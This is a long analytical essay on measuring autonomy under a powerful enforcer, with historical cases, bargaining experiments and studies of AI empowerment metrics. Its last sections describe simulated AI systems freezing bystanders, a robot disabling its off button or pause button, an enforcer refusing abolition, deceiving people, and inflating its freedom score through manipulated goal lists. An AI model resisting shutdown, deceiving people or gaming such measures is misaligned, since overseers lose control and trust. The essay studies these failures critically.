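Soviet troops had restored obedient governments in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that every nation should be free to choose its own system. In Poland's partly free election in June 1989, the opposition movement Solidarity won every seat it could contest in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the Senate, and Moscow did not intervene. By the end of the year communist rule had collapsed or was collapsing across the region, even in Romania, whose leader had long defied Moscow.

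In *Now Out of Never*, the economist Timur Kuran (1991) cited a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, in which 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them. He attributed the surprise to what he called preference falsification, in which people who disliked the regime hid their dislike in public because they feared the consequences. Each person could see others' public obedience but not their private opinions, so even the discontented underestimated how many others felt as they did.

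In Kuran's model, everyone has a threshold, the amount of public opposition at which they would join in. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first person protests alone, because nobody else will join until two people are protesting. If one of the people with a threshold of 2 becomes slightly braver and their threshold falls to 1, they join the first protester. The two of them bring in the other person with a threshold of 2, then the one with a threshold of 3, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

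Before the protests spread, the two societies look identical, with one dissident and nine obedient citizens. Their private opinions may be identical too, since a person's threshold for protesting depends on fear as well as belief. How people behave under an enforcer is therefore a poor guide to how they will behave without one. A small change in what they fear can greatly change what they do.

Events after a withdrawal can mislead as well. Once the old regimes had fallen, people who had been content with them had good reason to say they had always opposed them, and Kuran warned that this would distort later accounts of what people had wanted. Successors of the old communist parties returned to government after elections in Poland in 1993 and Hungary in 1994. These results suggest that opinion had been more mixed than it looked in 1989, though they don't prove that voters wanted the old system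 back, since those parties had accepted free elections.

A communist leader who opened up his country in 1989 might have been obeying Moscow rather than escaping its control, because Moscow itself now wanted reform. The events that went far beyond what Gorbachev wanted are better evidence of real autonomy. He had hoped to renew socialism, but within a year voters in several countries had chosen governments that meant to abolish it.

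### Britain outside the European Union

Britain's departure from the European Union led to far less change. EU rules stopped binding most of the country at the end of 2020, but Parliament had already copied them into British law to avoid sudden gaps. The government later counted more than 6,700 such laws. In 2022 ministers introduced a bill that would have made most of them expire automatically at the end of 2023. They abandoned that plan, and the final Act repealed about 600, many of them already obsolete.

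UK in a Changing Europe, a research group in London, tracks how British and EU rules have since diverged. It separates active divergence, in which Britain changes a rule it inherited, from passive divergence, in which the EU changes its rule and Britain doesn't follow. Up to 2025, much of the divergence was passive. The active changes included looser rules for gene-edited crops in England, the end of the cap on bankers' bonuses and a ban on exporting live animals for slaughter.

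Britain has since moved back towards the EU in some areas. In May 2025 the two sides agreed in principle that Britain would keep its food and plant health rules in line with the EU's as those rules changed, in exchange for easier trade.

Britain may have diverged little because it had mostly wanted these rules in the first place. Between 2009 and 2015 its ministers were on the winning side of about 87 percent of votes in the EU's Council. This evidence is imperfect, because governments often support a measure once they can see that it will pass. But it fits the idea that membership restricted Britain on fairly few subjects.

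The EU may also have kept much of its influence. British firms exporting to the EU still had to meet its standards, and a separate British rule would have meant two sets of requirements for the same product. The trade agreement lets either side respond, for example with tariffs, if the other's rules on labour, the environment or subsidies seriously distort trade. After more than four decades of membership, firms and regulators were also used to working with European rules.

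Each explanation implies a different amount of displacement. If Britain already agreed with the rules, membership had displaced its own choices very little. If Britain now followed them to keep market access rather than because the law required it, the displacement may have been large and may have continued after 2020. The best way to tell the two explanations apart would be to look at rules on purely domestic matters, which hardly affect exports. If ministers kept such a rule, it is more likely that they wanted it or had not found time to change it.

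### Laws that waited for *Roe* to fall

*Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court's 1973 ruling, stopped states from banning abortion early in pregnancy. Thirteen states passed "trigger laws" that would ban most abortions if the Court ever overturned *Roe*. South Dakota passed one as early as 2005. These laws showed, while *Roe* still held, what a legislature would do without it, which is what a researcher would like to know about regions under an enforcer.

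There was good reason to doubt that legislators who voted for abortion bans under *Roe* wanted them enforced. Passing a law that can't take effect is an easy way to please supporters, because legislators don't have to face its consequences. After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in June 2022, researchers could check whether those doubts were justified.

| Group of states | Conduct after the ruling |
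|---|---|
| Arkansas, Idaho, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas | Trigger law passed beforehand; a ban was in force by the end of August 2022 |
| North Dakota, Utah, Wyoming | Trigger law passed beforehand; state courts blocked it |
| Alabama, Indiana, West Virginia | No trigger law; the state later enforced a near-total ban anyway |

The laws were a very good guide to what state governments would try to do. None of the thirteen quietly dropped its ban once it became real, and ten were enforcing one within about two months. State courts blocked enforcement in the other three. Some legislatures found that they had written their laws badly, and Tennessee and Texas later revised their exceptions for medical emergencies.

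The absence of a trigger law was less informative. Alabama didn't need one because it had already passed an outright ban in 2019, which a federal court blocked. Indiana and West Virginia had none either, but they passed new bans within three months of the ruling. Legislators in a state without a trigger law might have been content with *Roe*, or they might have thought planning for its end was a waste of time.

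Trigger laws also showed what legislators wanted, but not always what voters wanted. In November 2022, when a ban was already in force, Kentucky's voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have ruled out a right to abortion. In 2024, Missouri's voters added such a right to their constitution. In both states, the trigger law was a poor guide to the views of most of those who voted.

Regions under a superintelligent enforcer could also pass conditional laws, such as one that would allow more building if the enforcer made a binding promise not to retaliate. But the American states could be this frank because the Supreme Court had no way to punish a legislature for disliking its ruling. Regions that feared reprisals for a policy would probably also fear them for announcing it in advance. A varied collection of conditional laws would therefore be good evidence that regions felt able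 to speak, but a lack of such laws could mean that regions were either content or afraid.

### Which world to compare with

When an enforcer withdraws, it also stops protecting the places it controlled. As Soviet control weakened after 1988, Armenians and Azerbaijanis began to fight over the region of Nagorno-Karabakh, and the fighting became a full war after the Soviet Union dissolved. Both governments were free of Moscow, but they made different choices under attack than they would have made in safety. In 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO, partly because they feared that Russia might come back. Researchers who treat a government's conduct after a withdrawal as its free choice will count the effects of fear and rivalry among neighbours as autonomy.

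A long period of rule also changes what people want. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared opinions in the two halves of Germany after reunification. East Germans were more likely to think that the state should provide for people, and the economists estimated that the difference would take one to two generations to disappear. By 1990, four decades of communist rule had shaped what East Germans wanted. Comparing them with West Germans gives some idea of what they might have wanted otherwise, but a global enforcer would leave no one outside its rule to compare with.

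In the five-region example, mean displacement from the regions' own wishes was 0.2, 1.2, 1.6, 0 and 3.8. The table shows how much the baseline matters by comparing the same policies with two other worlds. In the first, the enforcer remains, but everyone knows it will stop only policies above 8. In the second, there is no enforcer, and competition for investment pushes every region two points above the policy it wants, up to the maximum of 10.

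| Case | Policies in force | Policies under a confined enforcer | Mean displacement | Policies with no enforcer | Mean displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: regions trust the mandate | 1, 3, 5, 7, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 8 | 0 | 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 2.0 |
| B: regions are unsure of the line | 1, 3, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 8 | 1.0 | 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 3.0 |
| C: regions expect reprisals | 3, 3, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 8 | 1.4 | 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 2.6 |
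| D: other regions want similar things | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 0 | 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 2.0 |
| E: the enforcer assigns policies | 7, 1, 8, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 8 | 3.6 | 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 4.0 |

The no-enforcer baseline gives strange results. Regions A and D do what they want within the mandate and still score 2.0, because the enforcer protects them from a race none of them wanted. Case C, where regions fear reprisals, also looks better than case B, where they are merely uncertain. In case C, the region that wanted 1 sets its policy at 3 because it fears the enforcer. Competition would also have pushed it to 3, so its measured displacement is zero.

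The confined enforcer is probably the fairer comparison. It changes only whether people believe the enforcer will keep to its mandate, and leaves the regions' protection from one another in place. It is also a reform somebody could propose, whereas few people who want protection from engineered pandemics would accept a world with no enforcer. And it separates what the mandate openly forbids from what people avoid out of caution or fear.

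By this standard, the Texas case in the *Shelby* evidence shows a state obeying a stated rule. Texas waited until 2013 to enforce its identification law, like the region that wanted 9 and stopped at 8. The 44-point rise in photo-identification laws therefore mostly measures what Washington openly prevented. Local officials also treated voters' questions more fairly under preclearance, although nobody reviewed their replies. That effect is closer to the kind of influence that makes autonomy nominal, though few people would want it to disappear.

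We can't tell from this baseline whether the mandate itself is too broad. If the enforcer banned every policy above 2, the original regions would choose 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2. Their displacement from what they would choose under an enforcer confined to its mandate would be zero, but their displacement from what they wanted would be 3.2. Researchers should report both figures so that readers don't mistake a very restrictive mandate for freedom. Neither figure would show whether the enforcer had taught the regions what to want.

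No one has observed a perfectly confined enforcer, so researchers would have to approximate one. They could ask the enforcer to give a binding guarantee against reprisals on a few subjects in randomly chosen regions, then use difference-in-differences to compare those regions with the rest. The Voting Rights Act allowed a roughly similar comparison, because places with good records could apply to leave preclearance while their neighbours stayed under it. But those places had earned their release, so they were not typical. Random selection would solve that problem, but a region that doubted the enforcer's promise to keep to its mandate might well doubt the new guarantee too. Its policies would then stay the same whether it was content with them or afraid to change them.

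## Laboratory experiments with and without a veto

Experimenters can remove a veto for some people, chosen at random, and leave it in place for others, which nobody could do with preclearance or the Soviet army. Everyone knows the rules and has good reason to believe them. The stakes are only a few dollars, but researchers can observe what people do without the veto instead of guessing.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, each takes their share, and if the responder rejects, both get nothing. The dictator game is the same except that the responder has no veto, so the proposer's division always stands. The proposer represents a region choosing a policy, and the responder represents the enforcer.

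### How a veto changes offers

Responders turn money down when they think a split is unfair. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, most reject offers of 20 percent or less, so the threat of a veto is credible. If responders cared only about money, they would accept one cent, and a proposer who knew this could ignore the veto.

A proposer may therefore be generous out of fairness or out of fear. To separate these motives, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, compared the ultimatum and dictator games with and without real money. With real money, the two games had significantly different results, so fairness alone could not explain the offers. Whether they divided $5 or $10, more than half of the dictators still gave something, but on average dictators gave considerably less than proposers who faced a veto. Without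 real money, the ultimatum results were not repeatable, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how they would act under an imaginary enforcer.

In 2004 Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers on the ultimatum game. Proposers offered 40 percent of the money on average, and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games found that dictators gave 28.3 percent on average. The difference of 11.7 percentage points is only a rough estimate of how much the veto raises the average offer, because the two analyses cover different experiments with different participants and instructions.

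The rejection rate plays no part in this estimate. Suppose a selfish proposer with $10 to divide has the following beliefs about the responder.

| Offer | Chance that the responder accepts | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% | $0.90 |
| $2 | 40% | $3.20 |
| $3 | 70% | $4.90 |
| $4 | 95% | $5.70 |
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 |

The proposer offers $4, and the responder rejects it one time in twenty. The same person would give nothing as a dictator, when the responder has no veto, so the veto accounts for the whole $4. If the proposer knew that the responder would accept $4 and nothing less, the responder would never reject an offer, and the veto would still raise the offer from nothing to $4.

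An observer can't even tell from the rejection rate whether one veto is stronger than another, because vetoes can become rarer when the threat weakens or when it strengthens. Oosterbeek and his co-authors found that when there was more money to divide, responders rejected fewer offers and proposers offered a smaller share. This is probably because turning down 20 percent of a large sum costs the responder more, which weakens the threat. In the tolerance model, by contrast, a harsher penalty made interventions rarer by strengthening the threat.

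Inexperienced players also offered more than experienced ones. Perhaps proposers learn how little responders will accept and lower their offers accordingly. Communities under an enforcer might never learn how little it will accept, because one offer that is too low could harm them far more than losing a few dollars.

The effect of a veto also depends on what its holder knows. In *Social Comparisons in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) told responders the average offer before they decided. Responders became more likely to reject an offer of any given size, and proposers offered more. Telling responders that the total was $30, rather than only that it was $15 or $30, had about as large an effect. A superintelligent enforcer could compare every region with every other. If regions expected it to object to whichever region departed furthest from the average, they would have a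 reason to resemble one another even if the enforcer had no preferred policy.

### Giving without a veto

The average gift in the dictator game, where the recipient has no veto, is about 70 percent of the average ultimatum offer. The usual explanation is that many people care about fairness or about the other person, since the recipient can do nothing in return. These givers resemble a region that does what the enforcer likes for its own reasons.

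The averages don't show how many people the veto influences. In Engel's data, 36 percent of dictators gave nothing. If they would have offered 32.5 percent under a veto, they would account for the entire difference between the games, with no change in anyone else's offer. But the difference could also arise because nearly everyone offers a little more under a veto. A researcher could find out by having the same people play both games, although playing one might affect how they played the other.

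A dictator's gift isn't a perfect measure of private wishes either. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, describes a 2014 check of Engel's work by Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann, who found it robust with one important exception. Engel had reported no significant effect from letting dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it, but Zhang and Ortmann found that this option reduced giving. Someone who gives $2 purely because they want the recipient to have $2 can still do so when taking is possible. But some participants probably treat the list of options as a hint about how they should behave, and if taking is allowed, taking nothing may already seem decent. Even without a veto, people may be fitting their choices to what they think somebody expects.

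### A minimum that forbids little

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested whether a small restriction affects people's choices among the options it still allows. An agent started with 120 points and could transfer any number of them to a principal, who received two points for each one transferred. The principal could either require a minimum transfer of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment, or leave the agent free. Agents stated how much they would transfer in each case before they learned what the principal had done.

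When the principal imposed a minimum transfer of 5 points, the average transfer fell by about half, from roughly 25 points when agents were left free to roughly 12. The minimum ruled out only transfers from 0 to 4, so the average could only have risen if agents had merely complied. With a minimum of 10, the average fell from about 23 to 17.5. With a minimum of 20, it changed little, because the rule forced the least generous agents to give much more. Most agents reduced their transfers in response to control, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their autonomy.

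So a limit that forbids very little can strongly affect conduct well above it. But the agents moved away from what the principal wanted, which is the opposite of anticipatory obedience. If we take 25 as what agents wanted to give and 120 as what a selfish principal would prefer, the pull of the 5-point minimum is (12 − 25) / (120 − 25), or −0.14. Agents could act on this resentment safely because the principal had no further move and so could not punish them.

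Under an enforcer, fear might pull some regions towards its wishes while resentment pushed others away. The average pull could then be zero even though none of these regions was doing what it would otherwise have chosen. Researchers would need to measure both the average pull and the average size of the shifts, ignoring their direction.

Agents seem to have objected to the principal's decision more than to the limit itself. When the experimenters set the minimum at 10 and the principal had no say, agents gave much more than when a principal imposed the same minimum. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found in 2012 that a minimum often did no harm when both parties had agreed to it. In a later experiment, the harm disappeared when the minimum applied to both parties. People may therefore react less badly to a mandate they helped to write than to the same mandate written by the enforcer alone.

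The original effect may have been unusually large. In a study published in 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these costs were usually too small to make imposing the minimum a bad choice for the principal. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control* classifies the outcome as mixed. It is fairly certain that small limits can change permitted conduct, but much less certain that they can halve it.

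### What people pay to decide for themselves

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) introduced a way to measure how much people value a right to decide by what they would give up to keep it. A principal and an agent each choose a project and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project will succeed. Effort costs money, and only the player who ends up with the right pays for it. The principal starts with the right and states the lowest effort by the agent at which she would let the agent decide.

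In one version, the principal gets 220 points if her own project succeeds, 190 if the agent's project succeeds and 100 if the chosen project fails. If she keeps the decision, her best effort level is 60, which costs her 36 points and leaves her with 136 on average. If the agent decides and makes an effort of 40, she also averages 136. A principal who cared only about her average earnings would therefore give up the decision at any effort above 40. If she demands 60 instead, she will refuse an agent whose effort of 50 would have brought her an average of 145. An effort of 60 would bring her 154, so she wants 18 points as compensation for giving up the decision.

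Real participants also care about risk and about what the other person earns. In the second part of the experiment, each principal therefore put a price on two lotteries, without knowing that they came from her own earlier choices. One had the same chances and payoffs as keeping the decision, and the other matched giving it up at her stated minimum. The intrinsic value of the right is the price of the second lottery minus the price of the first. It averaged 27 points among the Swiss participants.

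Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment with 274 principals in France and Japan. The average intrinsic value of the decision right was 19 to 42 points, depending on country and version, or 13 to 25 percent of what the lotteries were worth. The value was positive for 89 percent of participants.

They also replaced the human agent with a computer program that chose its effort at random. The value should have shrunk if people had mainly wanted to escape another person's decisions or to have power over that person, but it stayed at about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. Ferreira and his co-authors therefore attributed it to self-reliance, the wish to carry out one's own decision. The motive is still in dispute, because a differently designed experiment by Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel in 2017 found that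 independence from others mattered. A program that acts at random is also a poor substitute for an AI with preferences.

Researchers could adapt this method to find out whether people think a right is real. Suppose a community would give up 27 points for a right that nobody can override, but only 9 for the same right under an enforcer that has promised to respect it. If the community values the right in proportion to its chance of being real, it thinks there is a one in three chance that the enforcer will keep its promise. This test could work even where tests based on policy fail because of observational equivalence. Two regions may both want 5 and choose 5, but if only one trusts the mandate, it will give up more points for the right to choose.

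The test needs people who care about deciding. Later experiments found that teams who agreed easily valued decision rights much less than individuals did, often at close to zero, while divided teams valued them very highly. A harmonious region might therefore pay almost nothing for either right, and we would learn little about how far it trusts the enforcer. The test also needs a guarantee that people find credible, and a way to pay that the enforcer can't observe or won't punish. The experiments so far have measured what people will pay for rights that the experimenters always honoured. Researchers would still have to measure what people will pay for a right that might not be honoured.

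### Small stakes and reliable rules

The French participants earned about 35 euros for two and a half hours. The value of 37 points was therefore less than one euro, and people who would pay one euro to make their own decision might not risk their livelihoods for it. Larger sums also change ultimatum offers, which is another reason not to apply a percentage from the laboratory to a region's land or laws.

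Most of these games also last only one round and are played between strangers. Ferreira and his co-authors ran ten rounds but gave no feedback until the end. Participants had no time to grow used to a veto, pass on stories about it or raise children under it, all of which could happen under a permanent enforcer.

The reliable rules that make these experiments clear also remove the most important doubt people have under an enforcer, which is whether it will keep to its limits. Participants answer test questions to show that they understand the rules, and the computer then applies them. Experimenters could restore some of the doubt by comparing two groups of proposers. The first group would face a responder who may reject only offers below $1. The second would be told the same rule but warned of a small chance that the responder will be able to reject any offer. If the second group offered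 more, the difference would be displacement caused by a confined enforcer.

Even then, the responder would be an ordinary person who sees an offer only after the proposer has made it, and who gives up $2 to reject an offer of $2. That loss makes many responders accept less than they would like. A veto held by an enforcer who loses almost nothing by intervening could affect offers by much more than 11.7 points.

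## Simulations of AI systems that shape human options

AI researchers can simulate a small world in which an AI, rather than a person, has power over simulated people. They run the simulation with the AI, then again with the AI switched off or replaced by a different one. They can then compare the runs, which would be impossible in real life if the enforcer were always present. Researchers also have to define freedom precisely enough for a computer to calculate it, and most of the difficulties come from those definitions.

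### Influence measured in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure they called empowerment. They pictured the world as a communication channel. An agent puts a message in by choosing an action, and reads it off by observing a later state of the world. Empowerment is the channel's capacity, the most information that the agent's actions can carry about later states:

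empowerment = the largest possible value of I(A; S)

A is the action, S is the later state, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is taken over every possible mix of actions.

Suppose a region can pass any of four land laws, and each leads to a different state of the countryside. Its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If an AI quietly undoes some of the effects so that the region can reach only two states, empowerment falls to 1 bit. If the AI steers every law to the same result, empowerment is 0, even though the region can still vote for any of the four laws. Empowerment is also 0 if the results vary at random whatever the region does, because knowing which law passed would not help an observer predict the result.

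*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, explains that the measure covers what an agent could do, whether or not the agent does it. A region that passes the same law every year therefore keeps its 2 bits, provided the other three laws would have worked. The measure thus separates unused options from closed ones, which look the same in historical records. But it gives a contented region the same score as one too frightened to try anything else.

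The empowerment score depends on how far ahead researchers look. If an enforcer lets any law stand for two years and then restores the old one, the region has 2 bits of empowerment when they look one year ahead and none when they look three years ahead.

The result also depends on which states count as different. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses "sensor" to mean whatever selects the parts of the future that an agent seeks to control, and the calculation includes only those parts. In an example from *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a robot can push a box but cannot detect where the box is, so it cannot perceive the effect of pushing. A very fine sensor causes the opposite problem by counting trivial differences. A region that can choose among ten building limits from 4.0 to 4.9 scores 3.3 bits if researchers record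 the decimals, while a region that can choose among limits of 1, 5 and 9 scores only 1.6. Rankings that count options have the same flaw.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used this idea to study a harm that nobody intends. An AI assistant helps one person, the user, in a space they share with a second person, the bystander. The researchers compared the bystander's influence under two assistants:

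disempowerment = influence with the reference assistant − influence with the trained assistant

The reference assistant acts at random. Influence here is simpler than full channel capacity because the researchers fix how often the bystander takes each action instead of searching for the most informative mix. They sum influence over a whole run, giving slightly less weight to later steps.

The world is a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each plan a path to a goal square, and when one of them arrives, that goal moves. The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's influence over the future and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither kind of training accounted for the bystander. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence across 100 random layouts for each level of ability.

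| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's influence | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The bystander lost influence in several ways. Some assistants that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal. Another left a bystander boxed into a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal. The other kind of assistant already assumes that the bystander will move at random, so it has less reason to stop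 the bystander.

These results suggest that a powerful AI's goal can matter more than its abilities. One kind of assistant did less harm to the bystander when it could move any box, probably because it then had more ways to help the user. An enforcer whose only goal was to prevent pandemics might resemble the assistant in the bottom right of the table. It would treat travel, trade and research as noise, which it could reduce by restricting them.

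The choice of reference assistant affects the results. A bystander who starts in a blocked corner loses influence compared with a world where a random assistant sometimes moves the box, but loses none compared with a world that has no assistant. Researchers simulating an enforcer could compare it with one confined to its mandate, a baseline that nobody can observe in real life.

The percentages do not generalize beyond these layouts, because the program that generated them boxed the user in at the start to give the assistant something to do. The simulated people also never learn, so a bystander keeps walking towards a blocked goal and anticipated reactions cannot arise.

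A more serious problem with studying an enforcer this way is that the algorithm for estimating influence in the paper's appendix has everyone else, including the assistant, move at random during the three steps it looks ahead. The estimate therefore reflects the position the assistant has left the bystander in, but not how the assistant would react to the bystander's next move. An enforcer that left every option open but was ready to reverse the choices it disliked would look harmless. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) avoids this by including the AI's own policy in the channel, so its planned reactions count.

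Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the sum of both people's influence. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's influence in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. An authority that protects everyone's influence may have to do less for each person it serves.

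### Counting the goals people could reach

Empowerment takes no account of goals, and it assumes that people choose perfectly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure that deals with both problems. They define a goal as a set of states that somebody might want the world to be in. The AI does not try to learn what anyone actually wants. It considers a wide range of possible goals and asks, for each one, how likely a person would be to reach it if they wanted it:

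power = log₂ (sum over all possible goals of probability^ζ)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 so that reliable control counts for more than a gamble. Heitzig and Potham usually set it to 2. The table compares their measure with empowerment for a region that has four possible policies and always chooses the best way to get what it wants.

| What happens | Empowerment | Power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
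| The region gets the policy it chooses | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| It gets its choice 70% of the time, and each other policy 10% of the time | 0.6 bits | 1.0 bits |
| The enforcer always imposes the same policy | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The enforcer draws a policy by lot | 0 bits | −2 bits |

The last row shows that an enforcer could not raise this score by making outcomes random, and would score higher by imposing one policy on everyone. I am not sure this ranking is right, since a region controls nothing whether its policy is set by lot or by decree. The negative number comes partly from the choice of scale. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, favour a ζ of 2 partly because it places pure chance as far below zero as full control is above it.

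The 2026 paper gives the formula a firmer basis. Heitzig and Potham list conditions that a measure of power should meet, and prove that together the conditions require a formula of this form. For example, adding an unreachable goal should change nothing, and power over two unrelated matters should add up. They also count a goal for less if it takes longer to reach. Finally, they combine the power of different people:

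combined power = −log₂ (sum over all people of 2^(−ξ × individual power))

The number ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula protects the weakest. If ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, meaning each can make one yes-or-no choice, their combined power is 0. If an AI takes away one person's choice and raises the other's power to 10 bits, combined power falls to about −0.001. No gain to the second person, however large, can offset the first person's loss. The protection weakens with more people. If three people have 1 bit each, their combined power is about −0.58, and taking away one person's choice while raising the other two to 10 bits increases it to about −0.003. With ξ at 1, an enforcer could therefore justify removing one community's last real choice by citing large enough gains in two others. To rule this out among a thousand communities with 1 bit each, ξ would have to be about 10.

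### How people choose and what they expect

The measure includes a model of how people behave, so it can allow for mistakes. In one version, a person who faces k options picks the right one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where a higher β (beta) means a better chooser. The ideal number of options is then about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1), which is about 6 when β and ζ are both 2. With these values, a person with 20 options has only 0.65 bits of power because they so often choose badly, and cutting the number of options to 6 raises this to 1.09 bits.

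Too many options can confuse people, but the same calculation would let an enforcer close fourteen options and report that people had become more powerful. If the enforcer rated people as worse choosers, with β at 1, it would leave them only two. Whoever estimates β therefore has considerable control over how much freedom the formula recommends.

People's expectations of the AI also matter. The 2025 version of the model assumes that a person expects the worst action the robot has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to make binding promises, not for its realism.

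The main example has a robot that can do task A or task B, and a human who wants one of the two and has two buttons to press. If the robot commits itself to doing A for one button and B for the other, a perfectly rational human gets the task they want and has 1 bit of power. If the robot does A whichever button is pressed, the human has 0 bits. If the robot secretly plans to respond to the buttons but has promised nothing, the human presses one at random, gets the right task half the time and has −1 bit, which is less than when the robot ignores the buttons.

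The 2026 version no longer assumes the worst and lets researchers supply their own model of what people believe. It still gives the robot a reason to make commitments. Heitzig and Potham prove that if a perfectly rational person thinks the robot might do anything it has not ruled out, the robot never does worse by promising to do what it would have done anyway.

This is an advantage over empowerment for studying an enforcer. Suppose a region could choose any of five policies, and the enforcer would allow them all. The region's power is then 2.3 bits. If fear of reprisals meant the region would pursue one of the five only a tenth of the times it wanted to, its power would fall to 2.0 bits, even though nobody had interfered. Empowerment would stay at 2.3 bits. But researchers can calculate this loss only if they already know how afraid people are, so they would still need evidence from outside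 the model.

### Promising behaviour and admitted flaws

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid. A locked door stood between a simulated human and part of the grid, and only the robot could fetch the key. The robot did not know which square the human wanted to reach. In all five training runs it picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn to be useful without guessing anyone's goal, but the test had one human and one map, so it is only a proof of concept.

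Most of the other results come from toy problems that Heitzig and Potham worked out mathematically. The robot asks for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order, because the human may have given it by mistake. In the 2026 version, if the human makes errors 10 percent of the time and is very patient, the robot asks once.

The robot usually leaves a pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It may also disable the pause button if it predicts frequent presses. In one example, the human has a power of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot keeps the pause button working only if the chance of a press at each step is below about 1 in 11.

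An enforcer built this way could refuse to let people abolish it and report that the refusal had increased their power. In Pettit's terms, it would be dominating them, since they would no longer control whether it kept its power over them. The formula can include removing the enforcer among the goals people might have, but other goals can outweigh it.

The robot may also deceive people. In another example, two people each decide whether to cooperate. When both know what the other will do, one cooperates and reaches their goal a third of the time, while the other takes advantage and always succeeds. If the robot makes each believe that the other will not cooperate, both cooperate and each succeeds three quarters of the time. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the lie raises their combined power from −3.3 to −1.8 bits. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether such behaviour is undesirable, and suggest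 a penalty for false beliefs in case it is. I think it is clearly undesirable in an enforcer, because people who act on beliefs it planted are carrying out its plan, even if they reach their own goals more often.

A robot that increases human power may also gain more power than it gives. Heitzig and Potham imagine a row of boxes full of switches, most of which have labels that only the robot can read. The robot hands over the switches that the human can use and keeps the rest. Each box increases the human's power but also widens the gap between the human and the robot, which researchers would miss if they tracked only the human's power.

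### Scoring well without giving freedom

These problems arise even when the AI pursues the measure exactly as its designers wrote it. An enforcer judged by such a measure might also look for ways to improve its score without giving anyone more freedom.

An enforcer could inflate a region's measured power by manipulating the list of goals. A region that can set its building limit at 1, 5 or 9 has 1.6 bits of power. If the enforcer bans 1 and 9 but persuades researchers to count ten slightly different versions of 5 as separate goals, the region's score rises to 3.3 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that people could misspecify or manipulate the list. They offer a version that treats every possible state as a goal, so it needs no separate list, but the score then depends on how finely someone divides the world into states.

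Bostrom's remark about diversity is a reason to check for staged variety, which is a greater danger when researchers have only a historical record. In case E of the five-region example, the enforcer's advice steers each region towards a different policy, and each region votes for that policy. The five votes match the five results, so the mutual information between votes and policies is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, the highest possible score for five regions.

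Rerunning the world with different votes might not expose the enforcer either, because a region's vote for something else might well have taken effect. Votes can still change policy, but the enforcer controls how the regions vote. A better experiment would rerun the world without the enforcer's advice and see whether the regions voted differently. Researchers can do this in a simulation, but only if the simulated regions form their wishes realistically, and none of these models is designed to explain where people's goals come from.

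Heitzig and Potham's measure counts goals that people might have, whatever they currently want. The enforcer therefore gets no direct reward for teaching people to want what it already offers, though it also loses nothing by doing so. The measure is better than a satisfaction survey because such teaching would improve the survey's results.

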